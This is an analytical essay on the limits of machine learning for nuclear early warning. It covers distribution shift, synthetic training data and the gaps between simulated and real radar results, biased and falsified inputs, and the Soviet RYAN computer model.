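The US Air Force has given an example of distribution shift in target recognition, rather than early warning. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described it in a talk covered by Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) picked up the story on 13 December.

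The experimental program performed well on its first data, which came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its own confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson gave no figure for the program's earlier accuracy, though people sometimes mistake the 90 per cent for an Air Force measurement of it.

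Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That is plausible, but the public account has too little detail to confirm it. He did not name the type of sensor or model, or say how many examples the testers used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so there is no way to tell which change lowered the accuracy. The 25 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the task. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time if the program had to choose among four equally common types of target, but 50 per cent of the time if it only had to say whether a missile was present.

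The experiment is therefore good evidence that such failures can be large, but weak evidence of their usual size. Models used in early warning would also face closely similar changes. The Space Force is preparing a new generation of infrared satellites, so a model trained on SBIRS data will eventually have to process data from a different sensor. A model trained mostly on test flights of single missiles would have to handle many at once in a real attack.

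### A missile the model has never seen

Falcone and colleagues imagine another kind of shift, in which a warning model overtrained on known Russian and Chinese missiles misclassifies data from a new North Korean one. They report no experiment, but it is easy to see how this error could happen.

A standard classifier has a fixed list of categories and divides a total score of 1 among them. Suppose the categories are a Russian missile, a Chinese missile and a space rocket. If a North Korean missile with an unfamiliar motor appears, the model has no category for it, but the scores must still add up to 1. It might give 0.7 to the Chinese missile, 0.2 to the Russian one and 0.1 to the space rocket, which looks like an ordinary identification.

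The harm from this error would depend on what else the operators can see. The track shows where the missile came from, so an analyst would have good reason to distrust a "Chinese" label on a missile rising from North Korea. A mistake about a submarine's missile would be harder to catch, because the launch point does not reveal whose submarine fired it. The worst case would be a model that classified the new missile as a harmless rocket or a false track and removed it from the screen.

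The problem will recur because states keep changing their missiles. North Korea claims to have ground-tested a motor about 20 per cent more powerful than the one it revealed in September 2025, according to 38 North. A ground test may produce some useful infrared data, but it does not show how the plume changes as a missile climbs into thinner air. Developers can fill the gap with simulated flights, but the accuracy of these is limited by the intelligence used to build them.

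### Is a nuclear crisis outside the training data?

The main argument against relying on machine learning in a nuclear crisis has two premises:

1. A learned model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data.
2. A nuclear crisis would produce inputs that do not resemble any available training data.

It follows that nobody can rely on the model in a nuclear crisis, which is when the need for it is greatest.

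Paul Scharre made this argument forcefully in a public debate in Washington in January 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he said that there are, thankfully, no training data for nuclear war. He said that AI systems are "effectively blind" outside the scope of their training data and should be expected to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. He pointed out that self-driving cars still sometimes drive into parked fire trucks, despite abundant data from real roads. He also warned that a model might predict correctly throughout peacetime and go wrong only in a crisis, so its good record would give no hint of the danger.

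Scharre's conclusion is stronger than his premises support. If a model is reliable only near its training data, there is no good evidence about how it will behave far from that data. It might fail badly, or it might have learned a pattern that still holds. But a government deciding whether to launch missiles needs positive evidence that its warning system works, so this lack of evidence is still a serious objection.

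The second premise is more doubtful, because it treats early warning as one task. A launch detector receives the brightness, position and motion of a hot spot. Burning rocket fuel gives off the same infrared light in a war as in a test, and gravity and air resistance are the same too. So in a political crisis unlike any in its training data, a model could still receive physical measurements much like those it was trained on.

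Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued the other side of the debate, relied on a similar argument. As reported, she defended using AI for pattern recognition, classification and flight-path calculation because it is fast, but she did not address the missing data. To do that, she would need the point about physics.

It is a good answer for detecting a single launch by a familiar kind of missile, but less good for hundreds of launches within minutes. The physics of each plume would be the same, but the sensor might see several plumes as one bright patch, and the software would have to keep hundreds of tracks apart. The 1,400 missiles that Iran fired in 2026 came over 40 days, an average of 35 a day. The attack of April 2024, with about 120 missiles in one night, is probably a closer test, but those missiles were medium-range. An attacker might also interfere with the sensors,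 which would change the data even if the missiles were familiar.

For classifying missiles, this solution works with types that have flown often. It fails with new types because their motors are different, even though the same laws of physics apply.

In attack assessment, software can calculate the number of missiles and their probable targets from the laws of motion, without learning from past attacks. Physics is little help in judging intent, which is the other half of attack assessment and most of strategic warning.

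Scharre and the engineers who might answer him are therefore partly discussing different tasks. His argument is convincing for judging intent but much less so for detecting plumes. Horowitz and colleagues, including Scharre, made the point more cautiously in 2019, when they judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. That judgment doesn't rule out a model that sorts tracks under supervision. Falcone likewise identifies removing false detections as one of the most natural early uses.

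Human analysts have no experience of nuclear war either, which is a further difficulty for Scharre's argument. Scharre answers that people can respond flexibly to new conditions and AI cannot. Petrov, for example, had never seen a nuclear attack but could reason about how one would probably begin. The contrast between people and AI is fair for a narrow track classifier but too sweeping for the large language models of 2026, which can often handle problems that do not appear in their training data. It is unclear whether these models could judge an adversary's intentions in a nuclear crisis.

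### Too few pictures of mobile launchers

Finding mobile missile launchers in satellite images is one part of strategic warning that looks more like ordinary pattern recognition. If many launchers leave their bases at once, an adversary may be preparing for war. Loss (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle*, a report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that machine learning will not find the launchers reliably.

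Analysts have relatively few confirmed pictures of launchers and many of other vehicles. Because of this class imbalance, a model can raise its accuracy by rarely or never reporting a launcher. Adding artificial launcher images would reduce the imbalance, but the model might then mistake trucks that resemble the artificial images for launchers.

Loss also argues that function distinguishes a launcher, and that a picture is a poor guide to function. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the official survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, whose infrared and radar signatures matched those of launchers. No learning algorithm was involved, but if the sensor data for two vehicles are the same, no model can separate them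 from those data alone.

Sharper images would not necessarily solve the problem, because each extra feature they show multiplies the number of possible combinations, an effect known as the curse of dimensionality. If each feature of a vehicle can take 10 values, two features give 100 combinations and six give a million. A collection of 500 launcher pictures can cover at most 500 of those million, so most new pictures will differ from every picture in the collection in some respect, often an irrelevant one. This limit is probably less severe than Loss suggests, since modern networks routinely learn from detailed photographs by finding the few combinations that matter, although they usually have many more examples to learn from.

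*AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) replies to an article in which Loss and his colleague Joseph Johnson made the same case. Kallenborn accepts that the technical problems are real but argues that AI would not work alone. Drones and other collectors could supply more training data, and analysts could use their knowledge of military doctrine to narrow the search, then check the model's findings against other images. Kallenborn also notes that the public has difficulty judging whether the data are sufficient because the collection is secret.

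The reply addresses false alarms better than misses. An analyst can look again and correct a model that marks a tanker truck as a launcher, but nothing prompts anyone to look when the model misses a launcher under camouflage netting. Loss's point about class imbalance mainly concerned misses. More peacetime pictures might not help much with those either, because they would show launchers in garrisons, on parade or on exercise, while crews in a crisis would be trying to hide.

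Both authors were writing about whether a state could find and destroy an enemy's launchers before they fired. The attacker would have to find nearly all of them, since even one surviving missile could do terrible damage. Strategic warning doesn't require finding as many. If a model found only half the launchers in each image, its counts might still show that an unusual number had left their bases, as long as it missed about the same proportion every time. Loss's argument therefore applies less strongly to warning than to a disarming strike. It would regain some of its force if the proportion missed rose in a crisis, because a lower count could then mean either that launchers had dispersed or that they were better hidden.

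### Partial remedies

Anomaly detection, the approach behind Agahi's proposal for monitoring sensors, avoids the need for examples of an attack because the software learns only from ordinary data. The simplest version measures how many standard deviations a reading lies from the average:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here x is the new reading, μ is the average of past readings and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose the known missiles burn for 180 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. A new missile that burns for 110 seconds has a z of −3.5. The software could label it "unfamiliar" and pass it to an analyst instead of classifying it as Russian or Chinese. Practical systems apply the same principle to many measurements combined.

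This would help in the North Korean case only if the new missile differed in something the software measured. A new missile that burned for 170 seconds would still count as familiar on this test. If 1 per cent of the 6,500 potential missile events each month were unfamiliar, analysts would have 65 extra cases to examine, most of them presumably harmless, such as new space rockets, odd reflections or sensor faults. A more worrying mistake would be to treat a nuclear attack as familiar. If the attack used well-known missiles, every track might look ordinary, so the software would also have to measure how many tracks there were and where they were heading.

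Transfer learning makes better use of a few examples. Engineers train a model on a related task with plenty of data, then adjust it for the task they care about. A model might learn how plumes develop from thousands of shorter-range missiles and space rockets, then learn the Hwasong-18's distinctive features from three flights. If the engineers hold most of the parameters constant after the initial training and adjust only a few hundred, the model is less able to overfit the three flights.

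The benefit depends on how much the two tasks have in common. A network trained on everyday photographs has learned to use edges, textures and shapes, which may help with satellite pictures of trucks. This training is likely to help less with a distant missile plume that fills only a few pixels of an infrared image, because the useful information is mostly in how the spot brightens and moves.

Pretraining extends the same idea to very large collections in which experts have not labelled every example. The model often learns by predicting parts of the data that have been hidden from it. A warning agency could pretrain a model on its whole archive of infrared events, including those nobody identified. This improves on the situation Loss described in 2019, because a model that already represents vehicles or plumes well can learn a new type from fewer labelled examples.

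Pretraining doesn't correct an unrepresentative archive. If every recorded Hwasong flight went almost straight up, a pretrained model would still have no real example of one on a normal attack path. For the same reason, a high score for learning from a few examples can mislead. If the test images come from the same sensor and viewing angles as the training images, the score shows that the model can learn from few examples, but not that it can handle the kind of change that made the Air Force's program fail.

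If developers build several warning models on one pretrained model, all of them may have its weaknesses, just as models trained on the same archive can share errors.

Large language models are the most ambitious use of pretraining for strategic warning. They are trained on a great deal of writing about past crises, deterrence and military doctrine, which they can draw on when a new crisis begins. But there have been few confrontations between nuclear-armed states, and accounts of what each side intended often rest on evidence that came out decades later. A model could give a well-argued assessment of whether an adversary was about to attack, but nobody could check its judgement against earlier cases, because no nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear attack on another.

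## Training on simulated missiles

Developers can fill gaps in the record with simulated launches. Launch detection has thousands of real launches to learn from, but the data for a missile that has flown once, or for an attack by hundreds of missiles, would have to be largely synthetic. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that a neural network for NC3 would have to learn from a dataset "built largely on synthetic data", which is right for those two cases but too sweeping for launch detection.

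Falcone and colleagues point out that such simulations depend on intelligence about the adversary's missiles. If that intelligence is wrong, the model would be biased, and there may be too few real launches to reveal the bias. They argue this briefly and without a worked example, but following one simulated launch from start to finish can show where the bias would enter.

### From an intelligence estimate to a labelled example

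An adversary may parade a new missile without ever having flown it. Analysts then estimate its size, fuel and thrust from photographs, reports of ground tests and other evidence, and any of these estimates may be wrong.

A performance model then works out how a missile with those properties would behave. Its burn time, for example, is the mass of fuel divided by the rate at which the motor burns it. Thrust is roughly the burn rate multiplied by the speed of the exhaust, so:

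$$t = \frac{m\,v}{F}$$

Here t is the burn time, m the mass of fuel, v the exhaust speed and F the thrust. If the analysts underestimate the thrust by 11 per cent and get everything else right, the model gives a burn time of 180 seconds for a missile that burns for 160. An error of that size is plausible, since North Korea claims a gain of about 20 per cent from one motor to the next.

Other software calculates the flight path and the brightness of the plume second by second. The path depends on the target that developers assume. If they copy the steep test flights of the Hwasong missiles, the simulated attack will follow the wrong path. The plume spreads out as the air gets thinner, and a model of this has to simplify the chemistry and gas flow. For missiles that steer, developers must also assume which manoeuvres are possible, and a network trained on the simulated flights learns only from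 those manoeuvres. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), for example, uses a simulated flight as the basis for predicting hypersonic trajectories with neural networks.

The next step is to turn the plume into what a satellite would record, including blur, sensor noise, clouds and reflected sunlight. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes how simulated images from heat-sensing cameras differ from real ones because of the way the software models heat loss, sensor noise and the compression of very bright and very dim signals into a limited range. A missile-warning satellite has different detectors from these drone-detection cameras, but its designers face the same kinds of error. If all the missiles in the training set are simulated and all the sunlit clouds are real, these errors could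 let a model tell the two apart by their noise without learning anything about missiles.

Finally, the software labels each simulated flight with the missile it was simulating, such as "missile A". These labels are always correct for the simulation, but if the estimate of the thrust was wrong, the simulated missile differs from the real one. Training adjusts the model until it reproduces the labels, so the model learns the mistaken thrust along with the correct physics.

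A warning agency can correct some of these errors much more easily than others. It owns the sensor, so it can measure the sensor's noise. It has years of recorded backgrounds, and it can check the plume software against missiles that fly often. But it cannot measure an adversary's new missile until the adversary launches it.

### A missile that burns out 20 seconds early

In an invented example, a classifier has to separate missile A from missile B by burn time alone. In the simulator, A burns for 180 seconds on average and B for 150, each with a standard deviation of 5. The best threshold is halfway between them, at 165 seconds, which is three standard deviations from either average. The classifier recognises about 99.9 per cent of simulated A missiles.

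A actually burns for 160 seconds on average, because of the error in the thrust. The threshold is one standard deviation above this average, so about 84 per cent of real flights of A fall below it, and the classifier labels them as B.

Some of that loss was unavoidable, because missiles that burn for 160 and 150 seconds are hard to tell apart. Even a perfect simulator would have led to a threshold of 155 seconds and a success rate of about 84 per cent. The error in the simulation put the threshold in the wrong place and made a difficult task look easy.

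Testing the classifier on held-back simulated flights would not reveal the error, even with a million more of them. The classifier would get about 999 of 1,000 such flights of A right, because the simulator gave them the same 180-second average as the training flights.

Real launches of other missiles would not expose the error either. In a fictional scenario by Saltini, set in 2029, a warning model trained on synthetic data detects every test launch correctly, then reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles that isn't there. The scenario proves nothing about real systems, but its reasoning is sound, because a model's perfect record on test launches is evidence only of how it handles similar launches.

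### Simulated tanks and measured tanks

There appear to be no public measurements of how well models trained on simulated missile plumes work on real ones. The closest well-studied case is the recognition of military vehicles in radar images, so what follows is evidence by analogy. The images come from synthetic-aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft or satellite combines many pulses into a detailed picture. ("Synthetic" here refers to the antenna. The pictures themselves may be measured or simulated.)

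Much of this work uses SAMPLE, a dataset that Lewis and others developed and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It has about 1,300 pairs of images of ten kinds of vehicle. One image in each pair is a real measurement and the other is a simulation of the same vehicle from the same angle.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes the developers' efforts to make the pairs match. They corrected old computer models of the vehicles and used photographs to set doors, hatches and equipment in the right positions. The radar's wavelength was only about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch could change the echo. The simulated ground was still flat and empty, the simulated vehicles had no dents or dirt, and the software used approximations because a full calculation of the radar waves would have taken too long. *Soft Segmented Randomization*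 (2024) adds that the simulated ground is too uniform, which makes its graininess visibly different from that of the measured ground.

A network trained on measured images classified other measured images almost perfectly, but one trained on the simulated images was much less accurate on measured images.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, tried to close that gap without using any measured images in training. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) gives the results. An ordinary network identified 64 per cent of the measured vehicles. Accuracy rose to 91 per cent when Inkawhich and colleagues added random noise to the images, switched off random parts of the network during training and softened the labels so that the network was never pushed towards complete certainty. Averaging several such models raised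 accuracy to almost 95 per cent.

Camus and colleagues suspected that SAMPLE was too easy a test, although the result looked close to a solution. SAMPLE's developers had photographs showing which hatches were open, which nobody preparing for a real operation would have. They had also shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

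So Camus and colleagues simulated ten kinds of vehicle again, this time from computer models found on the internet. The simulated bulldozer had its blade raised, while the real one had its blade on the ground. One simulated truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no winch. They tested on 3,203 measured images, taken from all round the vehicles. The method that had reached 91 per cent accuracy on SAMPLE reached 20 per cent on these images, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among ten classes.

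Camus and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the new simulations were simply bad. When they went back to SAMPLE, undid the alignment and added measured images of other variants of two of the vehicles, the same method fell from 91 to 48 per cent. A different training method also reached 75 per cent with their own simulated images, so those images did contain the necessary information. The most worrying detail for early warning is that training went smoothly in every failed run, with no sign in the training results that the model would fail on real images.

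More recent work directly measures how much a simulated test can overstate a model's accuracy. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, simulated 21,600 views of the vehicles, repeated them for nine kinds of rough ground, and trained models that reached 87 per cent accuracy on the 3,203 measured images. They also tested the models on a simulated counterpart of each measured image. Accuracy on these averaged about 94 per cent, even though the simulated test images had been distorted to imitate their differences from measured ones. The models therefore made about twice as many errors on the measured images, which is a milder form of the burn-time problem.

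The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In *CorteXforge* (2026), a network that identified types of radio signal was right 61.4 per cent of the time on simulated signals and 23.2 per cent on real transmissions. Its accuracy did not rise steadily as the real signals got stronger, so noise alone cannot explain the drop.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, finds that models trained on simulated pictures still often lose a good deal of accuracy on real ones. The loss in these experiments ranges from 7 to 71 percentage points and seems to depend mostly on how closely the simulation matched the objects in the test. The warning agency does not know how closely its simulation matches a new missile.

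A distant plume has fewer details to get wrong than a tank, so the gap between simulation and reality may be smaller. But Camus and colleagues could at least look at pictures of the real tanks afterwards and list their mistakes.

### Varying the settings at random

The training method that raised accuracy to 75 per cent relied heavily on domain randomisation, which is meant to make the simulated examples so varied that the real ones fall somewhere among them. Each time an image came up in training, the software changed the radar's resolution, the noise, the background brightness and the vehicle's position, and deleted some of the brightest spots. Camus and colleagues combined this with adversarial training, which alters each image slightly in whatever way most misleads the model.

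Randomisation helped most when the engineers' best guess was poor. In a simpler version of the system, without adversarial training, randomisation gave about 50 per cent accuracy. Fixed settings gave 43 per cent if the assumed background was about as bright as the real one, and 26 per cent if it was much too dark.

The 2026 experiment found the same benefit from varying the simulated ground under the vehicles. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, and models trained on images without these reflections were right 78 per cent of the time. Models trained with one of nine kinds of rough ground were right 82 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the kind. Training on all nine together gave 86.5 per cent, as good as the best single kind, so the engineers did not need to know which ground to simulate.

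For this to work, the engineers must vary the property that the simulation gets wrong, over a range that includes the true value. In the burn-time example, suppose they are unsure of missile A's average burn time and draw it at random for each simulated flight, with a mean of 180 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. The simulated burn times for A then spread more widely, and the best threshold drops to about 160.7 seconds. The classifier recognises about 44 per cent of real A missiles, up from 16, and mistakes 1.6 per cent of B for A, up from 0.1. If the engineers vary only the sensor noise and the clouds, the threshold stays near 165 seconds and the classifier does not improve.

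Using two simulators is another way to add variety. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) gave two simulators the same computer models of vehicles. Training on one simulator's images gave 80.6 per cent accuracy on measured images, training on the other's gave 86.4, and training on both gave 87.9. The gain over the better simulator was small, possibly because the two had so much in common. Two missile simulators given the same mistaken thrust would both produce a burn time of 180 seconds, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

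There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Camus and most of his co-authors work for Scalian DS, the French company that develops both simulators. They also tested successive methods on the same 3,203 images, which can lead a team to choose methods that suit those images. They report similar results from a trial with different targets and a different radar, in which the people training the models never saw the test data, but they give no figures.

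### Adding real recordings

A few real examples can help a great deal. *Augmenting Simulations for SAR ATR Neural Network Training* (2020) reports over 95 per cent accuracy on the SAMPLE dataset when 1 per cent of the training images were real and the rest were simulated images altered to look real. Without the alterations, accuracy was 89.6 per cent.

*RadarTwin* (2026) describes another way to divide the work between simulated and real data, for an indoor radar that had to tell 12 objects apart. A network learned from simulations alone which features of a radar echo were useful. A very simple classifier then learned the 12 categories from about 14 real recordings of each object. It was right 95.3 per cent of the time with the simulation-trained features and 89.7 per cent with the raw data. Simulation clearly helped, but the setting was much easier than early warning because the researchers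 could simulate the particular scene and had real recordings of every object.

When there are very few real recordings, adding them to the training set is often a poor way to use them. One real flight of missile A among 10,000 simulated ones would hardly move the threshold. The same flight would be very valuable as a check on the simulator. If A burned for 162 seconds, that would be 3.6 standard deviations below the simulated average, and the simulator would produce a burn that short only about once in 6,300 flights. An engineer who saw that would recheck the thrust estimate. Camus and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that measurements of a target are more useful for adjusting the simulator or validating the model than for training.

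If an agency has data from only one flight and its engineers change the simulator to agree with those data, the flight no longer provides an independent test.

### Adapting a model to the real sensor

Domain adaptation uses real recordings that nobody has labelled, which a warning agency has in abundance. *Signal Classification Recovery Across Domains Using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) sets out the usual method for radio signals. Training minimises a sum of two quantities:

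$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda D$$

The first, L_class, is the model's error on labelled simulated examples. The second, D, measures how much the model's features differ between simulated and real examples, and λ sets the weight given to D. The model has to learn features that separate the classes in the simulation and are similar in simulated and real data. *Boosting SAR ATR with simulated data* applies this approach to radar images and warns that the standard methods can discard features the classifier needs.

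The simplest version of adaptation for the burn-time example would shift all the simulated burn times so that their average matches the real one. If the real archive contains equal numbers of A and B, its average is 155 seconds. The simulated average is 165, so the simulated times and the threshold all move down by 10 seconds. This puts the threshold at 155, the best possible place, even though nobody told the system which real flights were A.

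But this depends on the mix of A and B in the real flights. If nine in ten are B, the threshold moves to the real average of 151 seconds, and the classifier labels about 42 per cent of real B as A. More sophisticated methods can fail in the same way if the real data contain the classes in very different proportions from the simulation. The proportions would certainly differ in early warning, because false tracks outnumber missiles by a thousand to one and some missiles are absent from the real data.

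A related technique trains a network to make simulated images look like measured ones. Camus and colleagues note that two teams, including their own, came close to 95 per cent accuracy with it. But they found that such a network could not convert simulated images of target types missing from its training data.

Real data can therefore correct how a simulator models the sensor and the background, but not how it models a new missile that has never flown. For the missile, analysts have to rely on randomisation, which works only if they don't understate how wrong their estimate might be.

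### Simulating an adversary's intentions

A missile simulator is based on gravity, air resistance and the chemistry of rocket fuel. It can still be badly wrong, but its errors are mostly in a limited number of inputs, such as thrust, and data from one good flight can reveal them. A simulator for strategic warning would have to generate crises, including what each government wanted and how its forces behaved as a result, without any known law relating a government's intentions to the movement of its launchers.

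Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers simulate thousands of crises, half of which end in an attack. In their simulations, mobile launchers disperse from their bases before 90 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of the crises that end peacefully. A model trained on these crises will learn that an attack follows 90 per cent of dispersals. This figure could be mistaken for a finding, but it follows from the developers' assumptions by Bayes' theorem. If in reality 1 crisis in 100 ended in an attack and launchers dispersed in half of the peaceful ones, an attack would follow only about 2 per cent of dispersals.

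More simulated crises would only reproduce the 90 per cent figure more exactly. Varying the simulation's assumptions at random would at least show how much the result depends on them, but nobody knows how widely to vary them. A real crisis would settle little, because the adversary's intentions often remain unclear afterwards.

Wargames replace the equations with people, which makes the behaviour richer. But the players are not the adversary's leaders and know that nobody will die, which may be why they use nuclear weapons more readily than presidents have. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) argues more broadly that commanders understand war through rough mental models that depend on context and political purpose, and that turning these into measurable quantities for an AI may be infeasible. The paper is about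 commanding forces in war, so it supports the argument about warning only indirectly.

### If there is no other way to cover an unseen attack

Supporters of simulation can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that, without simulated large nuclear attacks, a model has no examples of the event it is meant to detect. Camus and colleagues call simulation "the only viable alternative" even for vehicles, because no measurement campaign could cover every angle, setting and piece of equipment.

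A model trained on real data can also be less accurate on targets missing from that data. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images that included only one variant of the T-72 tank. It recognised that variant 93 per cent of the time and other variants 72 per cent of the time. A system they trained only on simulated images recognised T-72s of all variants 77 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second system also used a better training method, but it suggests that varied simulations can prepare a model for an unfamiliar target better than real recordings of a different one.

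This reply justifies training on simulated attacks. It also justifies testing on them, because a model that fails in a simulation with familiar missiles and correct physics will probably fail in reality too. Simulation is particularly useful where the missiles are well known and only their number is new. Engineers could build an artificial salvo of 200 missiles by overlaying real recordings of single launches. The plumes would be real, but the engineers would have to guess the timing and spacing of the launches.

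Simulated examples aren't accurate just because they are the only ones available, so the reply does not justify relying on a model because it passed its tests. A government could instead leave the classification of a new missile to analysts, who would know that the burn time was a guess. A classifier trained on a burn time of 180 seconds gives its answer with no indication that the figure was guessed. DIU's requirement that vendors document how they generated their data would help here, provided that someone reads the documents and checks the source of the 180-second figure.

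## Wrong, biased and falsified inputs

A model that has learned its task well will still give wrong answers if it receives wrong data. Data can be wrong by chance, but the people who collect it can also slant it, and an adversary can falsify it. The fullest historical case is RYAN, a Soviet programme that used a computer model and a worldwide network of intelligence officers to look for signs of an American nuclear attack. RYAN did not use machine learning, but its reports reinforced the fear that had prompted them, and a machine-learning system could do the same.

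### Random error, bias and deception

Random error changes from one measurement to the next and has no preferred direction. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Averaging removes random error but not bias. If every reading has the same bias b and a random error of typical size σ, the average of n independent readings has a typical error of:

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose noise in a satellite's detector shifts each estimate of a missile's launch point by about 5 kilometres. With no bias, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to about 1 kilometre. If the satellite is slightly misaligned, which shifts every estimate a further 5 kilometres east, the average of 25 readings is still off by about 5.1 kilometres, and more readings will not bring the error below 5 kilometres.

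Deception is error that an adversary creates on purpose. No formula gives its typical size, because the adversary chooses what to falsify and when, and can change tactics once the other side has adapted.

| | Missile warning | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Detector noise makes a plume look brighter in one frame and fainter in the next | An analyst counting trucks in hazy pictures sometimes counts too many and sometimes too few |
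| Bias | A misaligned satellite places every launch too far east | Officers abroad send alarming news because headquarters asks for it |
| Deception | An adversary produces signals that imitate or hide a launch | A double agent hands over a forged war plan |

Any of these errors can occur in the training archive or in the live data a model later receives. Scattered mistakes in training labels mostly make what the model learns less precise, but consistent mistakes teach it something false. Suppose an archive of 1,000 tracks includes 50 sunlit clouds over one desert that staff labelled as missiles. On a test that used those labels, a model that had learned the mistake could score 1,000 and rank above a model that identified every track correctly, which would score only 950.

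Other experts can detect such mislabelling by relabelling a random sample, using independent evidence, before anyone uses the model. A sample of 100 tracks from that archive would contain about five of the mislabelled clouds, enough to raise suspicion. But if an adversary had planted 10 false examples among 100,000, a sample of 100 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

Training a model on clean data does not protect it from errors in live data, such as the test scenario that reached NORAD's screens in 1979. Checks on live data have to be fast and mostly automatic. Software can confirm that a message came from a working sensor and not from an exercise, compare the sensor's readings with another sensor's, and show how old a database entry is.

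### RYAN's computer model

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, contains the most detailed description of the Soviet model. It calls the model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The US government declassified part of the review in 2015.

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could not assess the strategic balance without such a model. The model was mainly meant to identify situations in which declining Soviet power might tempt the United States to strike first.

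Its database contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and thought 70 would give a desirable margin. Below 40, they considered it dangerously inferior. The Politburo reportedly received reports once a month, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

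A score like this depends heavily on the weights. For example, suppose Soviet economic power was 30 per cent of America's and Soviet military power was 80 per cent. With equal weights, the overall score would be 55. If the economy counted for four-fifths of the total, the same figures would give a score of 40, the critical threshold.

The model's larger weakness was that it measured relative power rather than American intentions. KGB analysts connected the two by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might attack. If that assumption was wrong, better economic data would have made the estimate of relative power more precise without correcting the false warning.

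One partly censored passage of the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the censorship hides the basis for that claim. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model.

### What Moscow told its officers to look for

RYAN also relied on people. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched a worldwide effort to collect intelligence at a secret KGB conference in May 1981. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the instructions for this effort, drawing on KGB telegrams and the files of the Stasi, the East German security service.

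A telegram of February 1983 gave the KGB's London station 20 tasks. Officers had to find likely evacuation sites and shelters, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks as well as the people who would take part in a nuclear decision. By late 1984, the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. Some concerned activity in the White House car park. The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators to some degree.

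Many indicators had innocent explanations. If each of the 292 had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about 15 would appear each month. The surviving documents do not show how many would have had to appear together for the KGB to take them as a sign of attack. Some indicators, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle on a large scale, reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. The memory of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the whole operation, according to a CIA (1997) monograph.

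The best-known account of how the reports fed the fear comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Moscow then took alarm at what it had asked for and demanded more. He called this a vicious circle, and a simple formula shows how it could work:

$$S_{t+1} = E + k\,S_t$$

Here S is the level of alarm at headquarters in a given month, E is the alarm that outside evidence alone would justify, and k is the share of last month's alarm that comes back as new reports. With the outside evidence constant at E = 20, the alarm stays at 20 if k is zero, climbs towards 40 if k is 0.5, and climbs towards 100 if k is 0.8.

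American deception may have made this worse. The FBI told the Advisory Board that US agencies running double agents had sometimes supplied material that could imply an intention to strike first. The people who chose the material presumably had other aims, but a KGB officer searching for war plans could have read it as evidence of a planned attack.

### The dispute over RYAN's influence

In November 1983, NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and would have matched several of RYAN's indicators. Some historians consider it the most dangerous moment of the Cold War apart from the Cuban missile crisis, while others think the danger was much smaller. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams to KGB stations that reported a nonexistent alert at American bases and implied that one possible explanation was a countdown to a first strike. No RYAN report from that month is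 available to check how seriously Moscow took this.

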